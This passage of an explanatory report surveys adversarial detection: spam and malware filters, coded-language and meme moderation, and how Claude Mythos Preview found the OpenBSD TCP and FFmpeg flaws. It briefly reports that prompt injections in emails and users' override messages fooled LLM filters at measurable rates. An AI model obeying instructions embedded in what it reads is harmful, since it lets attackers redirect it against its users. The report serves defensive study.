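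Attackers can also easily evade the allowlist by using a program already on it. A command shell is a standard part of every Unix machine, so its name would normally be on the list and the sendmail attack would pass. Theseus uses information about what each process is connected to, so it at least has the information needed to flag a familiar program with unusual connections.

### Language models that sort alarms

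Security teams employ analysts to close false alarms and investigate the rest, a job known as triage. A language model can bring much broader knowledge to this job than an anomaly detector has. It can also examine a few hundred alarms instead of a million events, and the base rate of intrusions is higher among the alarms.

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 135 alarms from two collections and correctly identified all 80 false ones and 52 of the 55 real ones. Real alarms are far more common in this test than in practice. Even with no errors on 80 false alarms, the true error rate on false alarms could still be as high as 3.7% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, GPT-5 would mistake 37 of the 1,000 false alarms in the example above for real ones. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) objects that the test supplies a relevant recording of network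 traffic with each alarm. An analyst normally has to decide which records to look at.

A more realistic test gave much worse results. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), conventional detectors and a step that merged related signals reduced 422,509 events a day to 85 alarms, which a language model then sorted. A small model, flash-lite, let through 2.7 false alarms a day, but its recall, the share of attacks it kept, was 30%. Gemini 4, a far more capable model, had 37% recall and let through 3.3 false alarms a day. Letting flash-lite investigate with tools raised its recall to 47%, but false alarms rose to 18.7 a day. Information about the identities involved mattered about as much as the choice of model, since flash-lite's recall fell to 21% without it.

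The designers recovered some of the lost attacks with a fixed rule. The model could close an alarm only if it gave a confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk score below 0.9. Flash-lite had closed every alarm for 17 of the attacks. The rule recovered six of them but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

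## Spam and malware classifiers against senders who adapt

Spam and malware are far more common than intrusions, so filters have plenty of examples to learn from. But senders also learn quickly, by trying many versions and keeping the ones that get through.

### A small spam filter

A naive Bayes filter gives each word a weight according to how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. It is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of each other. A message's score is

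$$\ln\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})}+\sum_{w}\ln\frac{P(w\mid\text{spam})}{P(w\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

where the sum runs over the words $w$ in the message. Suppose that half of all mail to a linguistics mailing list is spam, so the first term is zero, and that the filter has learned these invented weights:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| pills | +3.0 |
| cheap | +1.5 |
| today | +0.5 |
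| thanks | −0.5 |
| lecture | −2.0 |
| syntax | −2.5 |

The message "cheap pills today" scores 5.0. Whether the filter should block it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1, delivering spam is worth −1 and blocking a legitimate message is worth −10. The filter should then block a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed $(1+10)/(1+1)=5.5$, which corresponds to a score of about 1.7, so it blocks this one.

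If the sender adds "syntax" and "lecture" but keeps the offer of cheap pills, the score falls to 0.5 and the filter delivers the message.

### A game between sender and filter

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled this contest as a game between the filter and the sender. The filter had the payoffs above, and they also tried penalties of 100 and 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message. The sender gained 20 for each spam message delivered and lost 1 for each added word. The sender's best response is therefore to add the fewest words that get the message through, provided that fewer than 20 are needed. In the example, no single word is enough, so the sender's best choice is to add "syntax" and "lecture".

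The filter can work out this response too. Let $A(x)$ be the message that the sender makes out of an original spam message $x$. When a message $x'$ arrives, the filter replaces $P(x'\mid\text{spam})$ with

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

This adds up the probabilities of all the originals that the sender would have turned into $x'$. One original of "cheap pills today syntax lecture" is "cheap pills today", which a spammer is likely to write, so adding the two extra words no longer helps the spammer.

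The test used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a real linguistics list. The table shows how much spam each filter missed when the penalty for blocking legitimate mail was 10.

| Sender's changes | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the filter that expects changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
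| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

This requires knowing what each change costs the sender, what a delivered message is worth, and that the sender is trying to beat an ordinary naive Bayes filter. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew all of the other's parameters. They thought this unlikely in practice but considered rough guesses plausible. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, and studied how an attacker could learn enough to evade it.

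The results are also a best case for the filter, because every altered message came from exactly the kind of sender the filter was designed for. A less competent sender might get more spam through. Because the formula assumes that any spammer who can disguise a message will do it, it gives an undisguised "cheap pills today" no chance of being spam, and the filter delivers it. The same assumption helped reduce false alarms, from two to none when the sender added words.

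This is a very narrow form of opponent modelling. The designers specify one imagined sender and a penalty for each change that sender could make to a message, and the filter calculates from those assumptions. This requires no general cognition, but the filter cannot detect when a real sender differs from the imagined one.

In a longer version of the game, the two sides took turns, unlike in games where the defender has to commit first. After each round, the sender learned a new naive Bayes model from the filter's verdicts and chose new words to add. The filter designed to account for such changes beat the ordinary one in every round, but the game never reached a stable state. For example, once spammers have used the word "syntax" heavily, it stops looking harmless and they drop it. Once it disappears from spam, it looks harmless again and they go back to it.

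### Malware still has to work

A malware author must make sure an altered file still runs and still does harm but, unlike the attacker in the usual image experiments, doesn't have to keep it close to the original. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) uses four constraints from earlier work: the attacker must be able to make the change to a real program, the program must keep its malicious function, the result must look plausible, and the change must survive any processing before the detector examines the file.

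These constraints make some changes much easier than others. Removing code may break the malware, but adding material that it never uses is fairly safe. File formats often have room for such additions. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) point out that Windows program files have redundant parts whose contents an attacker can change without affecting what the program does. Many attacks on malware detectors therefore add content to the file, much as spammers add words to a message. In one attack that Herzog and colleagues cite, inserting content into malicious PDF files cut the scores that the detector PDFrate gave them from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

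### Detectors that additions cannot fool

A designer can block this whole class of attack without predicting which additions an attacker will choose. Describe each file by a list of features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and write $x\le x'$ if $x'$ has every feature that $x$ has, and possibly more. A detector $f$ is monotonic if

$$x\le x'\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)\le f(x')$$

If the detector flags a file, it will also flag any version of that file with added features, even if the attacker knows exactly how the detector works.

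The small spam filter becomes monotonic if its designer sets every negative weight to zero. The message with "syntax" and "lecture" then still scores 5.0. But a linguist's honest message about the syntax of "cheap pills" scores 4.5, and the filter blocks it too. A monotonic detector can't use evidence that something is harmless, so it makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, applied the idea to Windows programs. The guarantee is useful only if attackers can't easily remove the features, so the researchers kept eight of 13 feature categories from an earlier detector. They kept file operations, for example, because ransomware has to read and write most of the files on a disk. They dropped the internet addresses that a program contacts because an attacker can easily change them.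 A signature from a trusted company is evidence that a program is harmless, but they counted its absence as suspicious instead, because an attacker can remove a signature but can't easily get one from Microsoft.

On average over five test dates, an ordinary detector with all the features found 74.6% of malware at a false alarm rate of 0.9%, while the monotonic detector found 61.9% at 1.0%. Some of this loss may come from the discarded features rather than the monotonic constraint, because the comparison changed both.

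Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by flagging a file if either detector flagged it. One such combination found 73% of malware at a false alarm rate of about 1%. The monotonic detector accounted for 56 of those percentage points, and an attacker couldn't hide any of that malware with the changes the researchers considered easy. The other 17 points were as vulnerable to evasion as before. Microsoft has since described using monotonic models in its malware protection. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes them for logs of running programs, so that extra harmless-looking activity could never lower the estimated risk.

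A monotonic constraint can still make a detector much worse at classifying unaltered apps. Herzog and colleagues tested detectors on Android apps from Google Play, using attacks that inserted code from harmless apps into malicious ones. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector evaded the best ordinary detector 64% of the time and nearly all the others at least 95% of the time. No attack evaded a monotonic detector. But a monotonic detector like that of Incer and colleagues had an F1 score of only 0.239 on unaltered apps, compared with 0.381 for a similar detector without the constraint.

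Their own detector, MalSets, reached 0.384. It turns each feature into 200 numbers and keeps the largest value in each of the 200 positions across all features. Most detectors add such values together, which lets harmless features cancel out malicious ones. MalSets then combines the 200 results using only positive weights, so an added feature can raise the final score but never lower it. This constraint reduced performance, as the same design reached 0.481 without it.

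MalSets also processes feature names with a general text model, so it can use names absent from its training data. This matters because 85% of the distinct names in the test period had not appeared in the training year. When the researchers restricted MalSets to a fixed list of 10,000 names, its score fell to 0.350. Some breadth of knowledge seems to help here, although that knowledge is about words, not attackers.

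The guarantee covers only additions. An attacker may still be able to do the same harm without the features that reveal the malware, and Herzog and colleagues call defending against this an open problem.

### Reading misspelled words

Spammers also disguise the words they need to keep. A person can easily read "piIls" with a capital I in place of the first l, but a filter that uses a list of known words may miss it. There are too many possible misspellings to add them all to the list.

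Google's RETVec changes how a filter turns words into numbers. According to *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), most language models look up words, or pieces of words, in a large table. RETVec instead encodes up to 16 of a word's characters directly, and a small neural network converts the result into 256 numbers. The researchers trained this network on words from 157 languages with 22 kinds of artificial typing error, so that a misspelled word gets numbers close to those of the original. The filter then treats the two similarly, even if it has never encountered that misspelling.

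Google (2023) reported that using RETVec in Gmail improved spam detection by 38%, reduced false alarms by 19.4% and cut the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%. In the tests that Bursztein and colleagues describe, the 38% is the share of spam missed by the old filter that the new one caught. The detection rate rose by only about 0.51 percentage points, at a false alarm rate of 0.80%, which implies that the old filter already caught nearly 99% of spam. The gain is still large for a service as big as Gmail.

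RETVec's network has about 230,000 parameters, compared with 8 million for the usual tables in the same tests. A better choice of input made the filter smaller and more robust here, although some theorems connect robustness with larger models.

In the researchers' tests, attacks that altered characters still fooled a small news classifier 44.8% of the time when it used RETVec, compared with 71.3% when it used SentencePiece, a common alternative. RETVec also does nothing to stop a spammer who spells everything correctly and rewrites the message.

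### How detectors perform now

Malware detectors do very well on files similar to those they were trained on. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files over 64 weeks. They trained a standard detector on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12, where it found 94.48% of malware at a false alarm rate of 1%.

They also put together a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. When the researchers had the files scanned again a month or more later, at least five products recognised each one. The table uses PR AUC, which is 1 for a detector that finds all malware without false alarms.

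| Malware in the test | PR AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary files from later weeks | 0.997 |
| Families absent from the training data | 0.899 |
| Files that all antivirus products first missed | 0.572 |

PR AUC tends to be lower when malware is rare, and malware made up half of the ordinary test but only about 2% of the challenge test. This can't explain the whole drop, because malware was even rarer in the test on new families, so the evasive files are also harder to detect. But the test leaves out malware that the antivirus products never found, because Joyce and colleagues used those products to decide which files were malicious.

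A disguise helps an attacker more when it is designed to fool a particular detector. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), an ordinary detector still found 99.8% of malicious files after a tool had automatically rewritten their code. The attacks that Herzog and colleagues tested were far more effective because the attacker chose each addition to lower a particular detector's score.

Commercial products make this harder by using several methods in turn. Ponte and colleagues describe products that first check a file against a list of known signatures, then use a model to examine it without running it, and finally run it in isolation and monitor its behaviour. The last step can take several seconds, so only uncertain cases reach it. This saves computation, but an attacker whose file scores low enough in the second step will avoid the third.

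Language models may write convincing phishing messages that old filters don't recognise, but the early evidence is mildly reassuring. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites a detector trained only on older phishing and harmless mail, which reached an F1 score of 0.91 on 333 targeted phishing messages written by a language model. Phishing messages still have to ask the victim for something, and perhaps these requests have changed less than the prose. But 333 messages is a small sample, and nothing suggests that they were written to evade this detector.

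### Retraining, reputation and cost

Spam and malware filters are usually retrained on new examples. Incer and colleagues measured how a malware detector performs without retraining. Their ordinary detector from March 2013 found 68% of the malware in the next batch of files, with a false alarm rate of 0.9%. By June 2014, it found only 47%, and its false alarm rate had risen to 3.8%. A retrained version found 77%, with a false alarm rate of 0.9%. Some of this decline may not be due to evasion, since harmless software changes too.

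Retraining on disguised malware helps some detectors much more than others. Herzog and colleagues added altered apps to the monthly updates of several detectors, with a simulated analyst labelling 400 apps a month. The attacker's success rate against one detector, DRMD, fell from 100% to 26%, but against an older one, Drebin, it stayed at 100%. New training data can also make a detector worse on other data. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026), detectors did badly on a malware collection called ERMDS when they had not trained on it, but training on it made them worse on another collection.

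A filter can also use evidence that is hard for the sender to fake. The monotonic detector of Incer and colleagues included a reputation score from the security company Symantec, based on how often a program had run on other people's computers. Its decision trees used this feature more than any other. To improve the score, an attacker would first have to get the program onto many machines. Mail filters can keep similar records of who has sent spam before, which makes a new address less useful to a spammer. But reputation doesn't show what a message or program will do. A patient attacker can earn a good reputation through legitimate work, as Jia Tan did with the xz project, or steal someone else's account.

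Raising the cost of disguising each message gives spammers less reason to do it. In the small example, adding two words costs 2 and a delivered message is worth 20. If each word cost 11, the disguise would cost 22 and the spammer would give up. But the cost has to be high enough. When Dalvi and colleagues charged their sender by the letter, the sender could still afford 200 letters per message, and the ordinary filter caught only four of the 481 spam messages. Someone who expects to steal a large sum from one victim can afford to spend far more than a spammer who sells pills, and language models make it cheaper to write a different message for each person.

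### More general, or only updated more often?

Filters can now process a wider range of inputs. RETVec accepts any language, and MalSets can use names that are new to it. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) describes language models trained on the code of about 800,000 Windows programs. None of these gains in knowledge requires the filter to model an attacker's goals or make plans.

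General-purpose language models have much broader abilities, but it isn't clear that this makes them better filters. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, and reports accuracy of up to 95%. On one set of English messages, however, their false alarm rates were 10.0%, 2.4% and 24.1%, while Google tested its Gmail filter at a rate of 0.80%. The two tests used different mail, and newer models would probably do better. The language models were also vulnerable to instructions addressed to them in an email, which a word-counting filter can't follow. This and other attacks succeeded between 10% and 40% of the time.

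Most of the general cognition in this arms race still seems to come from people. Analysts decide which features an attacker can't easily remove, and work out what an unfamiliar program does. Ponte and colleagues note that experts usually examine some files by hand to find new threats. Dalvi and colleagues expected that filters would always need regular human intervention, because adversaries are "resourceful and unpredictable". Defenders have mostly updated the filters with what these people learn, so the attacker's breadth has required breadth from the defending organisation more than from the program that checks each message.

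This division of labour works because a missed spam message does little harm and can become a training example. Someone reviewing pull requests has far fewer confirmed attacks to learn from, and a missed attack can do more harm.

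## Moderating coded language and changing memes

A malicious program, however disguised, has to do something on a computer that a defender can watch for. A post does harm through what people understand by it, so a moderator has to know how they will read it, which can depend on who is writing, to whom and when. "See you after school" is a plan between friends but may be a threat from a bully. Meanings can also change faster than anyone can retrain a filter, because a community can agree overnight to use an ordinary word as an insult.

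This makes moderation one of the best examples for the general cognition argument. There is no obvious limit to what a moderator may need to know, and working out what a speaker wants a particular audience to hear is a form of opponent modelling.

### Four disguises

Altered spelling is the simplest disguise. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "coc@!ne". To read it, a person only has to know what the letters look like, and filters with misspelling-resistant text features can handle many such changes.

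Writers can also replace a word with another word or a picture. This is a common form of algospeak, which *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) defines as language altered, in spelling or otherwise, so that its intended readers can still understand it but automated moderation is less likely to. In one of the paper's examples, small pictures replace "mask" and "brain" in a false claim that masks starve the brain of oxygen. The reader has to work out what each picture stands for from the rest of the sentence.

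A dog whistle has an ordinary meaning for most people and a second one for insiders. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "wonder-working power", which signals to evangelical Christians that the speaker is one of them. Listeners have to know how evangelicals talk to recognize the signal. Many dog whistles are hateful, and a speaker who is challenged can claim to have meant only the ordinary sense, just as the author of underhanded code can deny intending harm.

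The fourth disguise combines a harmless image with harmless text. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with the caption "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. The reader has to know how skunks smell and connect that with the caption.

Algospeak is meant to be understood by as many people as possible but not by machines, whereas a dog whistle is meant to go unnoticed by most people too. In some French online communities, for example, "Swedes" is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. *ToxiFrench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini took the word literally, and adds that a person who didn't know the code would probably have done the same. Understanding the term takes knowledge of this particular code as well as general cognition.

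### A code has to stay readable

A coded post has to make sense to its readers, just as disguised malware has to keep working. Fillies and colleagues tested how much this restricts a writer. They wrote 20 false sentences about COVID-19 and disguised each in seven ways, changing from about 10% to 50% of the words, to make 700 sentences. Seven language models judged whether each sentence was misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to restore the original words.

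The researchers described the results with a logistic curve. If $m$ is the number of changed words, the share of sentences that a model still flags, or still understands, is roughly

$$p(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{k(m-m_0)}}$$

Here $k$ sets how steeply the share falls, and $m_0$ is the number of changes at which it reaches one half. When the writer used code words, the share of sentences GPT-4o-mini flagged fell to half after about 2.7 changes, but the share it understood fell to half after only 0.85. With one kind of altered spelling, it still flagged over 80% of sentences after five changes and could restore most of the words.

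The test used models as stand-ins for human readers, so the same model was both the audience and the filter. Neither disguise gave the writer much of an advantage over a filter that had the same knowledge as the audience. In practice, the writer gains when readers have knowledge that the filter lacks. This counts against the third premise of the argument, that anticipating a strategy takes the same breadth as devising it. A moderator has to understand a code as well as its audience does, and many people in that audience could not have invented it. This is difficult on a large platform because it has thousands of audiences.

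### Hateful memes

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a set of 10,000 memes that a model could not classify from the text or the image alone. When annotators judged a meme hateful, they tried to make it harmless by changing only the image or only the text. In the skunk example, they could replace the skunk with roses, or keep the skunk and write "skunks have a very particular smell". A model that reads only the caption will classify the skunk and roses versions the same way, so it must get one wrong.

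Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would score 50%. Trained annotators scored 84.7%. The best model scored 69.5%, compared with 62.8% for a model that used only the text and about 53% for one that used only the image. The competition that followed used a new set of test memes. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (Velioglu and Rose, 2020) describes an entry that scored 76.5% and came third out of 3,173 participants.

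Those models are now old, but newer general-purpose ones haven't made specialised classifiers obsolete. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) collected 9,895 memes whose meaning depends on a small detail, such as a gesture or a single word. Their classifier matches individual words with parts of the image and analyses the meme as a whole. It had an F1 score of 0.88 for harmful memes and 0.77 for hateful ones, beating the general vision-language models they tested. However, it had trained on memes from the same collection, and a platform can't train on memes that don't exist yet. Nobody was trying to fool the models in either study, so the scores measure average performance.

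### Knowing a code and looking for one

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles and asked GPT-3 what they meant. They varied whether the prompt defined "dog whistle" and whether it asked what the term "secretly" means. The table shows how often the answer contained the hidden meaning.

| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
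| Definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning of 80% of the terms in response to at least one prompt, so it often had the knowledge but didn't use it until the prompt suggested there was something to find. A more suspicious reader would have done better on this test, but every term was a real dog whistle, so the test could not show whether the same prompts would make GPT-3 find hidden meanings in innocent phrases. Alarming prompts did cause similar false positives in models reviewing code.

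GPT-3 also did much worse on terms from the internet (29% across all prompts) than on those from formal politics (56%). Journalists and scholars write about political dog whistles, and the model may have learned from their explanations.

Moderation software of the time was easier to fool. The researchers filled 237 hateful sentence templates with slurs, dog whistles or ordinary group names, then ran the sentences through Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic language. On average, sentences with dog whistles scored much lower for toxicity than otherwise identical sentences with the ordinary names.

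### New slang

In China, some people use "Android" to call somebody low-class, in contrast to people who own Apple phones. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 974 terms that have harmless literal meanings but newer uses that are insulting or refer to sex, crime or sensitive subjects. They trained a small model, SeTox, to look up unfamiliar terms on the web before judging a sentence. The test had 490 sentences with harmful uses and 134 with harmless slang.

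| System | Harmful uses detected |
|---|---|
| Perspective | 5.9% |
| Best of four Chinese moderation services | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the model SeTox is based on | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% |
| SeTox without web search | 87.6% |
| SeTox | 92.9% |

Judging by the published figures, SeTox wrongly flagged only two of the 134 harmless sentences. A small model with web search therefore did about as well as much larger models without it. The larger models might also improve with web search, but the result suggests that this task requires recent knowledge more than broad reasoning.

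The test probably overstates how useful web search is, because Cui and colleagues included a term only if the first page of search results showed its harmful meaning. When a code first appears, a search would find no explanation of it.

A moderator could instead learn the code from the people using it. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) asked the model Llama 3.3 to define words from two extremist forums. On one forum, 44.7% of its definitions were correct when it had only the word and an explanation of in-group language, and 90.3% were correct when it had full instructions and ten posts containing the word. On the other forum it reached only 73.5%, perhaps because members used more acronyms, which are hard to guess from context. Examples can also be misleading, as with one word that had a mocking second meaning but whose ten example posts were all about actual helicopters.

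Someone still has to notice which words to investigate. De Kock and colleagues used a statistical method to find candidates based on who used a word and when, and experts then checked them. The method does not depend on what the words mean, but it requires enough posts to reveal a pattern.

### Recent models on coded posts

Firoozfar and colleagues tested models on 2,000 ordinary English social media posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Two people had marked which posts contained coded language, and about 45% did. The researchers also listed 11 ways to encode a meaning, such as abbreviating a word, using a cipher or giving an existing sign a new meaning. They then repeated the test on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps without adapting the list. The table shows the share of posts and reviews that each model classified correctly.

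| Model | English, no list | English, with list | Chinese, no list | Chinese, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 58.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 54.9% | 62.9% |

Two simple classifiers trained on the English posts scored about 68% when tested on posts found with keywords absent from their training data. Platforms face the same situation when a new coded term appears, so the language models' broader knowledge seems to be an advantage. Newer models would probably do better.

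The list describes methods rather than every code word, so a designer can write it without predicting the next one. With the list, GPT-5.4's recall on posts containing ciphers rose from 59% to 95%. Existing signs with new meanings remained the hardest kind, with 71% recall, because a reader can't work out an arbitrary new meaning from the sign itself. A less complete list can be worse than none, since two of the four older lists in the test slightly lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy.

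Chinese has plenty of training data, and models may do much worse in languages with little. Direct evidence on moderation in such languages is scarce. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger of two moderation models answered 85% of general-knowledge questions correctly in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI cautions that these scores don't measure moderation, but a model that scores lower on general knowledge in Yoruba than in Spanish is unlikely to do better with Yoruba slang than with Spanish slang.

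### Models that read the rules

Platforms change their rules as well. A traditional classifier learns a rule from thousands of labelled posts, not from the rule's text. If the platform changes the rule, its staff have to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an alternative, a model that receives a written policy along with each post, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could give it a policy on posts about cheating and later change the rule by editing the text. OpenAI uses a similar internal model, Safety Reasoner, and can update its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier.

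Although gpt-oss-safeguard can be updated faster, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In a test with several policies at once, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard classified 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Accuracy on each individual policy would be higher.

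Reasoning about every post also takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's product launches. In some areas, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose what the larger model examines. As with malware scanners that work in stages, a post that gets past the small classifier never reaches the better model.

Other designs also make policy updates easier. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds similar past cases and classifies a new post by a vote over their labels, so moderators can change a policy by relabelling cases. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), one model describes a post in words and another applies the policy to the description. A policy model trained without any real rule-breaking posts did almost exactly as well as one trained on the full data.

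A policy against insults doesn't help much if the model doesn't know that "Android" can be an insult. Moderators can add a glossary to the policy, but then they have to keep up with new slang themselves.

A model that reads a post may also follow instructions in it. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make gpt-oss-safeguard produce a phrase that its instructions prohibited. The attempts failed 73% of the time with the larger version and 51% with the smaller one. The test used the models as chatbots, so the rates may differ in moderation. Still, a writer who can try many messages needs only one to work.

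### Signals other than meaning

Moderators can avoid some of the difficulty of interpreting coded language by looking at how a post spreads and who is spreading it. An account created an hour ago is more suspicious than one with ten years of ordinary posts. Fifty accounts that post the same odd phrase within a minute may be working together, whatever the phrase means. People who understand a code can report it. A platform can also limit how quickly any post spreads, which gives moderators more time to find out what it means. Moderators can combine these signals with the content, and an example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the account's name alongside the post.

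Acting on any of these signals also affects innocent people. Suppose that one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, and that a limit on new accounts slows half of those posts and 3% of the rest. Out of a million posts, it will slow 500 harmful ones and 29,970 harmless ones. That may be acceptable for a short delay, but not for deletion. Fans and protesters also post the same words at the same time, and an urgent flood warning spreads as fast as a rumour. Insiders who like a coded insult have no reason to report it, while a hostile group can report someone who has done nothing wrong.

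Screening for coded language has a similar drawback. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most terms in their glossary have harmless meanings that may be more common than the hidden ones. "The Federal Reserve" is sometimes an antisemitic dog whistle, but people usually mean the central bank. Some terms came from the groups they are now used against, so a filter that flags them may silence the people it is meant to protect. People also use codes to avoid censorship by authoritarian governments. Firoozfar and colleagues' test measured only whether a post was coded, and they advise against using such detection to remove posts automatically.

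### Disagreement about the rules

Worst-case performance is defined in terms of the correct verdict on each input, but people disagree about that verdict for many posts. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) relabelled 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, judging separately whether each was uncivil (rude or dismissive in tone) and whether it was intolerant (for example, prejudiced against a group).

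| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

A platform that bans rudeness and one that bans intolerance would disagree about 19% of these memes, even with perfect moderators. Herrmann and colleagues argue that rude speech can still contribute to democratic debate, whereas intolerance threatens it. Others may prefer a more polite forum. A more intelligent moderator could predict more accurately who would object to each meme, but those predictions would not determine whose objections should count.

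People also disagree when they apply the same definitions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the study's two experts was 0.77 for incivility and 0.78 for intolerance. Agreement between the experts and a trained non-expert was only 0.37 to 0.42. Some of people's errors in the original Hateful Memes test may therefore be disagreements about what is hateful. If so, a model that matched every label would only be agreeing with one group of annotators.

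Whether a moderation decision counts as an error can depend on the rules applied. SeTox correctly identified a code for gay films in one post and labelled the post safe. Cui and colleagues counted this as a mistake because distributing such films is illegal in China, but many platforms elsewhere would have accepted the label.

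## How language models find software vulnerabilities

It is easier to measure how well language models find software vulnerabilities than how well they detect hateful memes, because people usually agree on whether a program has crashed but may disagree on whether a meme is hateful. In 2026, the models became very good at finding vulnerabilities in existing software. Most of these vulnerabilities are accidents, so nobody wrote the code to mislead the model, as a saboteur might with a pull request. But finding them still requires working out what an attacker could do to the program, and if the argument for general cognition is right, this should take reasoning as broad as the attacker's.

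### The search loop

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, in April 2026. At first, it gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they used the model to search for vulnerabilities.

The model first scores each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that checks logins or interprets raw data from the internet gets a 5. Separate copies of the model then each examine a different file, starting with the highest-scoring ones, so that they don't all find the same flaw.

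Each copy of the model works on an isolated machine that holds the source code and a running version of the program. Its instructions are little more than a request to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong and runs the program to test it, adding debugging code where that helps. It may repeat these steps many times before it reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, in which case it includes an input that demonstrates the flaw. Another copy then reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and interesting, which filters out problems that would affect almost nobody.

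Human reviewers check the most serious reports before the maintainers see them. In 198 such reports, the reviewers' severity ratings matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time.

### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

One of these searches found a flaw, since patched, that let anyone remotely crash a computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw was in its code for TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses. Under TCP, the sender numbers the data it sends and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. The receiver can acknowledge separate ranges, such as 1–10 and 15–20, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. When a new acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD deletes any gaps the acknowledgement fills and adds any new gap it reveals to the end of the list.

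The code checked the end of an acknowledged range but not the start. The missing check is usually harmless, because acknowledging data from before the beginning has no extra effect.

The code also relied on the list containing at least one gap whenever it added another to the end. This fails if a single acknowledgement deletes the only gap and reveals a new one. For both to happen, the acknowledged range would have to start at or before the start of the gap, and also after all the data the receiver had already acknowledged. That looks impossible, because the gap comes before the latest acknowledged data.

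It would be impossible with ordinary numbers, but TCP's numbers return to zero after $2^{32}$ steps, like the hours on a clock. The code treated $a$ as earlier than $b$ if $a-b$, stored as a signed 32-bit number, was negative. This is correct only if the two numbers are less than $2^{31}$ (half the cycle) apart. On a 12-hour clock, the equivalent rule is that one time is earlier than another if the hand takes less than six hours to move from the first to the second. Nine o'clock is then both later than four and earlier than two, because it comes five hours after four and five hours before two. In the same way, a number far from the real data could pass both of OpenBSD's tests, and because the check on the start of the range was missing, nothing ruled it out.

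None of these weaknesses would matter much alone. The model had to detect that the first made the third possible and that the third made the second dangerous.

The same researchers describe a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that also came from an unstated assumption. Its decoder numbered each slice, or section, of a frame and used 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, but nothing prevented a video from having enough slices to reach that number. FFmpeg had been tested with fuzzers for years, but random changes to normal videos are very unlikely to produce so many slices.

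### Where the attacker comes in

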